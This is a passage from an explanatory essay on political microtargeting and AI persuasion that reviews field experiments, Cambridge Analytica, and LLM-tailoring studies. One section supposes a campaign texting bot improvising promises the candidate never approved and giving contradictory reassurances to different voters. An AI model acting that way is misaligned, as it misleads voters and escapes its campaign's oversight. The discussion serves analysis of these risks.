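Prummer also reports that polarisation increased as more people got internet access, as the model predicts. But the internet brought partisan news sites and social media as well as targeted advertising, so this finding cannot show how much of the increase came from campaigns.

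*Echo Chambers* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion using a model with different assumptions. In that model, a party that has chosen a moderate candidate gains nothing by telling its own supporters, because its chance of winning stays at one half. It does better to advertise the candidate to people who lean towards the other party, provided that advertising is cheap enough. Targeting then helps moderates, because the party can advertise them to the voters most likely to be pleasantly surprised. Campaigns therefore have a reason to move away from the centre if they use the data mainly to excite their own side, and towards it if they use the data to win over the other side.

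Polarisation may also make targeting more useful. In Titova's tax example, if the second group wants a 5-point rise instead of a 4-point one, the challenger's chance of winning increases from 30 to about 34 per cent. Voters who are further from the status quo are unhappier with it, so they will accept a vaguer promise.

### When nobody at the campaign has read the text

The replies about doorsteps, pamphlets and leaks come from a time when people wrote the messages. Anyone who found one of Kennedy's two million pamphlets knew what all the others said, but a leaked text from a bot shows only what one voter read. To expose a contradiction, a journalist would need texts from at least two voters, and the campaign could dismiss either one as a software error.

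Suppose a bot holds 10,000 conversations, about the number of people who replied in Wisconsin, and in one of every 100 it makes a promise the candidate never approved. If one in 200 of the voters who receive such a promise shows it to a journalist, the expected number of leaks is 0.5, so most likely nobody would find out. Public ad archives would help little, because companies built them for advertisements rather than conversations.

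The fear of leaks can restrain a candidate who is deciding whether to make two incompatible promises, but a language model can produce them without anyone deciding to. It might tell both a villager and an environmentalist that the candidate "shares your concerns" about the wind farm. Each reply may be defensible by itself, much like the true but vague messages in Titova's model. The campaign can still respond to the risk in advance by limiting the bot to approved positions, but it then gives up some of the flexibility that made the bot attractive.

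It is unclear whether a promise that no one in the campaign has read should bind the candidate. An overeager volunteer can also invent a promise, and most people would probably forgive a candidate for one such case. The excuse is weaker when the promise comes from an automated system that the campaign chose, instructed and connected to thousands of voters in the candidate's name. A voter who relied on the system's answer had no way to tell an approved promise from an improvised one.

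Bots are in one respect easier to hold to account than volunteer canvassers, because they can leave a complete transcript of what they told each person, while canvassers leave a few notes at most. A campaign could search its transcripts for contradictions every evening and send corrections the next morning, but it has less reason to do so if nobody outside the campaign can ask to see them.

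## The view that the danger is exaggerated

Sceptics doubt that targeted messages change many votes, and a candidate who makes two incompatible promises gains nothing if neither changes a vote. For microtargeting to swing an election, a campaign must know voters well enough to tell what would persuade them, a message based on that knowledge must persuade them more than an ordinary one, and the effect must last until they vote. Because each step can reduce the effect, the reductions compound. Suppose a campaign reads 60 per cent of its audience correctly, tailoring adds two percentage points of support among those people, and a quarter of that gain lasts until election day. Tailoring would then raise support across the whole audience by 0.3 points.

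Those numbers are invented, but there is evidence for each doubt. Hersh found that public records contain little about who is persuadable. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored messages had no overall advantage over its generic ones, as did Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. The evidence on whether persuasion lasts comes mainly from ordinary campaigning.

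### How many votes ordinary campaigning changes

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements from American campaigns, and added nine studies of their own. In the last two months before a general election, contact raised support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The data were compatible with anything from a loss of 0.29 points to a gain of 0.55, so the true effect may be zero.

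When campaigns contacted people more than two months before an election and researchers polled them straight away, support rose by an average of 2.1 points, but the gain had gone by the time anyone polled again. In one experiment, television advertisements raised support by 5.4 points, but the later estimate was slightly below zero. Fading is only part of the explanation, because late contact usually failed even when researchers measured its effect immediately. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and that nearly everyone chooses by party label.

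Their own studies are especially relevant to texting bots. Canvassers from Working America, a national organisation, asked people at the door which issue mattered most to them and their families, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. These conversations were tailored and led by trained people, yet their average effect on votes was also zero.

Campaigns on ballot measures, where no party label guides the voter, were an exception, gaining an average of 3.2 points. The bus tax vote would be a ballot measure, so the county campaign would gain about 640 votes if it did as well with all 20,000 people it wants to persuade. The estimate for primary elections was higher, at 4.5 points, but much less certain.

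Working America also found persuadable people in some general elections by running experiments early in the campaign and seeing who responded. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing people based on polls, experience and intuition. Careful audience selection can work, but it takes large experiments that few campaigns can afford.

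Even if an advertisement has a small average effect, targeting could make it much more effective if it attracts some people and repels others, because a campaign could show it only to those it attracts. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The 49 campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The estimated effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees, as did people inside and outside the battleground states.

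The study by Coppock and colleagues is good evidence against large gains from matching advertisements to groups, but weaker evidence against modest ones. They estimated that the advertisements' effects on voting intention had a standard deviation of two points, nearly three times the average effect. If that variation is real (they could not confirm this), a campaign that could identify its best advertisements would do several times better than average. They also didn't test whether responses varied with personality, which Cambridge Analytica claimed to exploit.

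### Online advertising at full scale

A pollster objected that testing a single advertisement is like giving people one potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) met this objection in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by testing an entire campaign. Over eight months in 2020, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It aimed them at persuadable voters in five battleground states, most of whom did not follow politics closely, and withheld them from a random control group. Voters outside the control group saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

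Turnout did not change overall, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) confirmed these figures but found larger effects with a different statistical method.

If about 65 per cent of the Biden leaners supported Biden, a 0.4-point increase in their turnout gave him about 1.2 net votes per 1,000 people. Acronym spent roughly $4.50 per person, so each net vote gained this way cost thousands of dollars. But the advertisements were meant to change minds, and the researchers measured only whether people voted, so we don't know how many switched sides.

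It does cast doubt on the claim by Kim and colleagues that messages against voting cut turnout by 1.9 per cent in 2016. Telling people to boycott an election may work differently from attacking their candidate, but it would have to be far more effective to have that effect. Aggarwal and colleagues call it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertisements changed turnout enough to decide that election.

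*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with Meta, on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. Removing only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own data also had no reliable effect.

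Targeting was routine, with 62 per cent of the political advertisements on Facebook in the comparison group relying on targeting data. Campaigns mostly targeted their own supporters. Of the presidential advertisements, 46 per cent asked for donations and only 26 per cent tried to persuade, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than decided voters.

The study was large, but it could still have missed an important effect. Because people saw mainly their own party's advertisements, Allcott and colleagues could estimate what a party gained. Their best estimate was two net votes per 100 people, with a plausible range from just below zero to about four. They could rule out more than 30 net votes per $1,000, but an earlier estimate for television was only six votes per $1,000. Facebook advertising could therefore have been worthless or several times as cost-effective as television.

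The benefits of targeted messages may be exaggerated too. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan et al., 2024) reports three British trials of advertisements urging under-registered groups to join the electoral roll. Many people saw and clicked on the advertisements, but registrations did not rise.

### What Cambridge Analytica took, and what it could do

Cambridge Analytica was part of a British group, SCL, and wanted to sell voter profiles to American campaigns. Researchers at Cambridge University had found that people's public "likes" on Facebook could predict their personality. Liking George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, for example, could indicate a conservative and conventional person. The firm hired Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the university, to apply this research, partly because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook was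 about to stop apps from collecting data on their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year.

According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a survey company recruited Americans in the summer of 2014, for a few dollars each, to answer questions and let an app collect their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first. The app then displayed a promise not to download their name "or any other identifiable information", but it took their Facebook user IDs, which lead straight to their profiles. It also took their gender, birth date, city, likes and list of friends. It collected much the same data from those friends, along with their names.

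According to the FTC, the app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 American users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan trained a model on the users' survey answers, used it to predict the friends' personalities from their likes, and matched the results to voter records. Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million American voters.

SCL advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which had seized the firm's computers, told Parliament in October 2020 that this was probably an exaggeration. A partial inventory from 2015 listed 3,000 consumer data points on 100 million people, 570 Facebook likes on 30 million, and ten personality measures on 30 million. Most of the data was therefore the ordinary commercial kind that, according to Nickerson and Rogers, adds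 little to predictions.

The methods were ordinary too. Analysts mostly used free, widely available software, and the ICO thought their predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public. The ICO found that the firm did only limited work on the UK Independence Party's data around the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and that Kogan's data could not have been used there because it covered American voters.

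The ICO suspected that campaigns in the United States had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not establish which data went into which campaign. Without that information, nobody can estimate how many votes the profiles changed, if any. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had conceded in the *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018) that "we may never know" whether voters were unknowingly influenced.

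The breach of privacy is not in doubt. In December 2019 the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users. The firm, by then bankrupt, did not respond to the case. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine in Britain, and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, was banned for seven years from serving as a company director.

Some critics deny that the 2020 letter was an acquittal. A former member of the parliamentary committee that had pursued the case objected in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was narrow. The letter did not address a Channel 4 News report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting. The objection is fair, because a regulator looking for breaches of data law may miss other wrongs. But an attempt to deter voters, however serious, is not evidence that personality profiles worked.

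### Fears about AI in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI-made fake videos of politicians to an atomic bomb. There were real incidents, such as automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on elections and that older sources of influence had mattered more.

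Other researchers accept this account of 2024 but doubt that it is a good guide to later elections. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe for stability. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that experiments in four countries have since found that conversations with chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases.

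Simon responded to these experiments in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, arguing that AI's effect on elections will probably remain limited because political views are hard to shift and people are generally sceptical of political messages. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a similar forecast, partly because most people will continue to consume little political news.

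The critics are right that 2024 was a weak test. The best-known incidents involved fake audio and images, and campaigns' texting bots spread later, in 2026. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest treating their result for GPT-4 as a lower bound on what tailoring by language models can achieve. But a better model does not remove every obstacle. Nearly everyone the bot texted in Wisconsin ignored it, and Working America's canvassers changed few votes even among people who talked to them at the door. A randomised trial of a campaign's bot, run shortly before a general election and measured by how people voted, would be more informative than further argument about 2024.

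### When small effects matter

Small effects can decide close races, as Coppock and colleagues themselves point out. In an election with four million voters, one in 800 is 5,000 people, and if they all switched from the opponent, the margin would change by 10,000 votes. But the opponent is campaigning too and may win back a similar number. Small effects are therefore most worrying when one side has much more money or much better tools.

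Early voting may also help a campaign. In Acronym's trial, the gap between the effects on Biden leaners and Trump leaners was one percentage point for early voting, larger than for turnout overall. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming, but a message's effect has less time to fade if people can vote weeks before election day.

The objections about privacy and fairness do not depend on whether the messages persuade anyone. The FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica rested on a false promise to users, regardless of how the profiles affected votes. The bus campaign skipped likely supporters, who would hear nothing from it even if its messages were weak.

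## Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

A tailored message is worth sending only if it is more persuasive than the best message the campaign could have sent to everybody. This is a demanding comparison, because the generic message may already have outperformed dozens of other drafts. Many experiments use an easier comparison, which accounts for much of the disagreement about tailoring.

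### When tailoring can help

The bus campaign has 20,000 voters to persuade, half of them under 60. Suppose it tests its two messages, one about the cost of commuting and one about getting to hospital, on some voters from each age group. The table gives invented results, in percentage points of added support for the tax.

| Message | Under 60 | 60 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 6 | 4 | 5 |
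| Hospital | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Best message for each group | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The best single message, about commuting, wins over 1,000 people if the campaign sends it to everybody. Tailoring by age wins over 1,100, so it adds 100 people, or half a percentage point.

In general, the gain from tailoring is the average of each group's best result, minus the best average that any single message can achieve. Call the effects of the commuting message on the two groups C₁ and C₂, and the effects of the hospital message H₁ and H₂. For two groups of equal size,

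gain = ½[max(C₁, H₁) + max(C₂, H₂)] − max[½(C₁ + C₂), ½(H₁ + H₂)],

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. In the example this is 5.5 − 5, or 0.5.

A campaign that knows these numbers exactly can't lose by tailoring. But it gains nothing if the same message works best in both groups, even if one group responds far more than the other. If the hospital message moved older voters by 3 points instead of 5, everybody should get the commuting message, and knowing people's ages wouldn't help. That is why Coppock and colleagues' finding that Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to campaign advertisements in much the same way is discouraging for tailoring.

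Sending voters the wrong version quickly erases the gain from tailoring. A younger voter who gets the hospital message moves 3 points instead of 6, and an older voter who gets the commuting message moves 4 instead of 5, so the average mistake loses 2 points. If a share *q* of each group gets the wrong version, tailoring yields 5.5 − 2*q* points. At *q* = 25 per cent that is 5 points, no better than sending everyone the commuting message, and at 40 per cent it is 4.7. Birth dates in a voter file should seldom be wrong, so the bus campaign is fairly safe from this problem. A campaign that sorts people by a guessed trait, such as anxiety, could easily misclassify a quarter of them.

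The campaign can limit the damage because sending the hospital message to a younger voter loses more points than sending the commuting message to an older one. If the chance that a voter is 60 or over is *p*, the hospital message moves that voter by an expected 3 + 2*p* points and the commuting message by 6 − 2*p*. The hospital message is better only when *p* is above 75 per cent, so the campaign should send the commuting message to anyone less likely than that to be 60 or over. Caffier and colleagues gave charities similar advice after their experiments on donation appeals.

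The example also shows how an experiment can overstate the benefit of tailoring. If researchers compared voters who got the right version with those who got the wrong one, they would find a difference of 2 points (5.5 against 3.5). The campaign would gain only a quarter of that, 0.5 points, because without tailoring it would send everyone the same version, which would still be the right one for some voters.

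### Choosing among tested advertisements

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) first tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people in 2022, according to MIT News' *Study*. One set supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and the other opposed a universal basic income. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom.

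In the second stage, more than 5,000 people were split into four groups. One group got only basic information about the policy. The other three also saw an advertisement: a random one, the one with the best average result, or one that the model picked for each person based on one to four of their characteristics.

The model's picks were about 70 per cent more persuasive than the single best advertisement. On immigration they were more than twice as persuasive, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. MIT News reports that the benefit varied substantially between the two policies, so the gain on basic income must have been much smaller. A 70 per cent gain adds about 2 points if the best single advertisement moves opinion by 3 points, but only 0.7 if it moves opinion by 1 point.

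Using more than one characteristic brought no further gain. This matters for privacy because a campaign that knew only people's party might get the whole benefit without building detailed profiles. One likely reason for the result is that each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group. Four yes-or-no traits divide people into 16 groups, so if 1,000 people test an advertisement, each group has only about 60 of them, and the advertisement that seems best for a group may have come out ahead by chance.

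A further experiment let the campaign choose both the issue and the advertisement for each person. The researchers found no evidence that this tailoring was more persuasive than sending everyone one well-tested advertisement, although it was clearly more persuasive than sending untested ones.

A real campaign would struggle to repeat the result on immigration. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that a company selling widgets can see who bought one and adjust its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed. The bus campaign would need to run its own large trial, in one county and before a single vote. Tappin and colleagues therefore showed what tailoring can do once testing has established which messages suit which people.

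### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for each reader

Language models can write for a particular reader without any record of how similar people responded, which seems to make this testing unnecessary. Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether this kind of tailoring works. Their 8,587 participants reported ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and engagement with politics. For some participants, GPT-4 used some of these facts to write a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Other participants read a generic message, or one that GPT-4 had tailored to traits they did not have. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group, in percentage points.

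| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four issues | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

With all four issues combined, the only statistically significant difference was that the generic messages did better than the falsely tailored ones (P = 0.016, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 16 times in 1,000). The tailored messages scored 1.4 points below the generic ones (P = 0.226) and 1.7 points above the falsely tailored ones (P = 0.152), but chance could explain either gap. On sanctions and NATO taken separately, the generic message did significantly better than the tailored one. The renewable energy results are weak evidence either way, because nearly everyone already supported it.

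The bus campaign's formula cannot produce these results, because in it tailoring never does harm as long as the data are right. The formula assumes that the campaign picks each group's best message from a set it has tested. GPT-4 wrote new, untested messages, and some of them were apparently worse than the general argument they replaced. The facts may still have helped somewhat, since on NATO the true ones worked significantly better than the false ones.

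Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and no single trait worked better than another. The tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to nearly everybody, so tailoring has nothing to add. GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe. It may also have reduced each group to its most common opinion, so that a Democrat with unusual views read an argument written for a stereotypical Democrat.

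Teeny and Matz, who had published evidence in favour of tailoring, objected in a letter that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages. They also argued that tailoring based on ten simple social and demographic facts could be expected to show no effect, and that richer psychological data would have worked better.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point. Their figures supported it, because readers of a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to think it would best persuade somebody "somewhat similar" to themselves. They called the second point puzzling, because party, age, race and gender strongly influence political opinions, and campaigns have this information but mostly lack psychological profiles. They added that they had never claimed tailoring could not work.

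The two sides were partly answering different questions. Testing one model with one set of instructions cannot show that tailoring never works, so Teeny and Matz were right to want more tests. But Hackenburg and Margetts chose the more useful data for judging what campaigns can do now. A campaign can try to infer personality from online behaviour, as Cambridge Analytica did, but its inferences will contain errors.

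Argyle and colleagues got a similar result from two experiments in May 2024. GPT-4 argued against the opinions of 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 people on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read one based on their earlier survey answers, and others had one of two kinds of conversation with the model. All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one.

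The experiments could reliably detect a difference of 2 points or more. They could therefore rule out the large effects that people feared after Cambridge Analytica, but they would have missed the half-point difference in the bus example. To detect half a point as reliably as 2 points, a study needs about 16 times as many people, or roughly 30,000 for each issue. In an experiment with 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring added 0.43 points. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes this gain as small compared with the effect of other changes to the model or its instructions.

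Argyle and colleagues' design may also have worked against tailoring. They had a language model sum up the main argument of every message in one sentence, and the summaries for tailored and generic messages overlapped strongly. They wanted this overlap so that they could compare ways of presenting an argument rather than the arguments themselves. But it also means that most readers of a tailored message got the usual reasons in different words. The bus campaign's two versions give different reasons, which is probably a more promising way to tailor.

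### Experiments that favour tailoring

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities and moral outlooks. One instruction was to write an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is reserved and quiet". In most of the studies, participants saw messages written for different kinds of people, and the researchers tested whether they preferred the ones written for people like themselves.

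Tailored messages usually appealed more to the people they were written for. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. The effect was most consistent for messages aimed at extraverts and people open to new experiences, while messages for agreeable people had no special appeal to them. The climate speeches worked similarly. People who valued loyalty gave more points to a speech about protecting "the people and places that you love", and people who valued fairness gave more to one about justice for poor communities.

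Tailoring had a weaker effect on how much people would pay. In one study, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than another would pay about $33 more for the iPhone in the advertisement tailored to extraverts. When each participant saw only one version, tailoring still affected ratings, but its effect on willingness to pay was no longer statistically significant.

Only the last study compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. For each of 297 people, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, based on the trait on which that person differed most from the average. People who first saw the tailored advertisement for Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. There was no significant difference for the sneakers. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip leaves more room for tailoring, since it can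 mean museums to one person and nightlife to another. A bus network is more like the trip than the sneakers, because people use it for different things.

The researchers had planned to tailor messages to each person's whole personality, but dropped this when ChatGPT responded with one sentence for each trait in turn. This may help explain why Hackenburg and Margetts saw no benefit from adding facts.

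In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) scored ten real political advertisements from British Facebook on how well their text should suit people who are open to new experiences. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its score was closer to their own openness. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. The effect of matching narrowly missed significance with GPT-3 (P = 0.057) and was significant with ChatGPT, though less than half as large as with the real advertisements.

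Simchon and colleagues estimate that a matching style would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, which would matter in a close election. But this figure counts people whose rating of the advertisement would rise past the middle of a five-point scale, and some of them may already have agreed with it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion of a party or policy changed. Members of the same research group again found an advantage for tailored advertisements in later experiments, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the advantage remained when people were warned.

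### What the 81 per cent figure means

Defenders and critics of tailoring most often quote a result from a debating experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 people argue assigned sides of questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in online debates of about ten minutes with each other or with GPT-4. In some debates, the researchers also gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

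When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such data. This does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 per cent of people, or 81 per cent more people than human debaters did, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a human opponent had a 50 per cent chance of bringing somebody to a certain level of agreement, the odds would be 1 to 1. For GPT-4 with the data, they would be 1.812 to 1, which is a chance of about 64 per cent (1.812 ÷ 2.812). A starting chance of 10 per cent would rise to about 17 per cent.

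Comparing GPT-4 with data to a person without data also mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the data, which would turn an even chance into about 60 per cent, but the uncertainty is wide, ranging from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent.

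The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04) and called it evidence that tailoring had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error, which changed the value to P = 0.07, and said they "cannot conclusively establish" an extra benefit from tailoring in this comparison. The advantage of GPT-4 with data over ordinary human debaters still stands.

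A 48.7 per cent rise in the odds would be a large gain if it were real, and the experiment was too small to rule it out. Other results weaken the case for tailoring. Human debaters did no better when they had the same data. Campaigns often have to argue about topics on which people hold strong opinions, and on those topics even GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was no longer significant. GPT-4's arguments with and without the data also hardly differed in language features such as emotional tone and analytical style.

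### Why the results conflict

The main experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Outcome | Comparison message | Traits | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Changed opinion | Best tested advertisement | One to four, such as party or age | About 70 per cent, uneven across issues |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Changed opinion | Generic text by GPT-4 | Demographic and political | None found |
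| Argyle and colleagues | Changed opinion | Generic text by GPT-4 | Survey answers | None found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Changed opinion | GPT-4 debating without data | Demographic and political | Uncertain |
| Matz and colleagues | Ratings and willingness to pay | Mostly text for other types of people | Personality and moral values | 20 of 33 effects significant |
| Simchon and colleagues | Ratings | Advertisements that fitted less well | Openness to experience | Small |

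The choice of outcome matters because people can admire an argument without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes or intentions. That correlation is moderate, with ratings accounting for about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that ratings may overstate persuasion, partly because participants give the answer they think is expected of them. Their review included seven studies comparing language models with people, and only one, the debating experiment, tested tailoring.

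The choice of comparison message probably explains even more. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies cannot show whether a matching message does better than a neutral one or a mismatched message does worse. In the bus example, the gap between the right and wrong versions was four times the gain from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts found the same pattern with real messages, where only the falsely tailored ones clearly did worse than the generic ones. Evidence that people prefer messages written for their own type is therefore mainly a reason to avoid guessing their type wrongly.

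Tailoring messages to psychological traits might still work better than tailoring them to age or party, as Teeny and Matz believe. The existing studies can't settle this, because those that used personality tended to measure ratings rather than changes in opinion. They also had the advantage of accurate data, since participants filled in a personality questionnaire. A fair test would use personality scores that a campaign could obtain, compare the tailored message with a strong generic one, and measure opinions before and after.

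"Generic" is also harder to define in a debate than in a leaflet, because a model that knows nothing about its opponent at the start can still respond to whatever the opponent writes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) includes ratings of how newer models behaved in persuasive conversations. Even under the plainest instructions, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all scored higher for tailoring their messages than for building rapport or admitting trade-offs. Experiments like Salvi and colleagues' therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person, so a small effect does not mean that adapting is useless.

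"Tailoring" covers several techniques, which Yazan and colleagues suggest may explain some of the conflicting findings. They cite an older distinction between signalling that a message is for the reader, telling readers something about themselves, and choosing content relevant to why they act as they do. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide its tailoring, which removed any benefit from signalling. A health department that writes "for parents of children born in 2015" uses this signal openly, and may get more attention as a result.

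Of the experiments that measured opinion change against a good generic message, the one by Tappin and colleagues found by far the clearest gain from tailoring. It was also the only one that first tested which messages worked on which people. In the others, researchers gave GPT-4 facts about a person and left it to infer what would persuade them. Even when a voter's age is easy to find out, it takes an experiment to learn whether voters of that age respond better to, say, a message about hospitals.

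The effect of tailoring also depends on the topic. Tailoring helped much more with messages about immigration than about basic income, and more with messages about Rome than about sneakers. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* also treats topic as a factor in how well personality-based messages work. An average over many topics could hide a few on which tailoring is well worth the effort.

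### Newer tests and newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old models, so a null result for GPT-4 is no longer good evidence about what the newest models can do. Several tests published in 2026 still used versions of GPT-4.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) divided 835 Americans into five groups. One group read arguments that GPT-4 had tailored to their profiles, on ten questions such as whether to ban fossil fuels. Their opinions changed no more than those of people who read neutral text. This suggests that tailoring was not enough to make these texts persuasive, but no group read generic arguments by GPT-4, so the study does not show whether tailoring helped or hurt. The researchers also chose their sample size with the 81.2 per cent figure from the debating experiment in mind, so they could have missed a smaller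 effect.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it can adapt to a person's physical reactions. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adjust its tone. Before participants knew the chatbot was receiving these measurements, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

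The gap is striking, but 24 people is a very small sample, and the experiment had no equivalent of false tailoring. The chatbot might have done just as well with somebody else's heart rate. When it had the data, it also asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, and that style may have been persuasive in itself. Campaigns cannot measure a voter's pupils through a text message, but the makers of headsets and watches may one day be able to offer advertisers similar measurements.

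Other recent results are similarly mixed. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies to hateful posts can be more persuasive when they take account of context. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements made by language models and by people, and the models did better with broad appeals than with tailored ones. Participants were evenly divided when both advertisements were tailored to personality, choosing the model's 51.1 per cent of the time, but they chose the model's 59.1 per cent of the time when both relied on broad appeals, such as an expert's authority or a product's popularity. The second comparison also included images, so tailoring was not the only difference.

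A better model will not necessarily make tailoring more valuable. If it improves every kind of message, all the numbers in the bus campaign's table rise together, including the 5 points for sending everybody the commuting message, and tailoring still adds half a point. That gain grows only if the model gets better at judging which reason suits which person, or at using that judgement without stereotyping. Even a GPT-6 model understated the differences between groups in Verasight's simulated polls, and a model that does this will also misjudge when a separate message is worth writing.

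## Does cheap conversation at scale matter more than tailoring?

A campaign might gain more from talking to every willing voter than from knowing anything about them beforehand. On this view, automation matters because it makes competent persuasion cheap and interactive, and personal data add little. This is true only if conversations persuade people better than messages do and enough voters take part.

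### What a conversation adds

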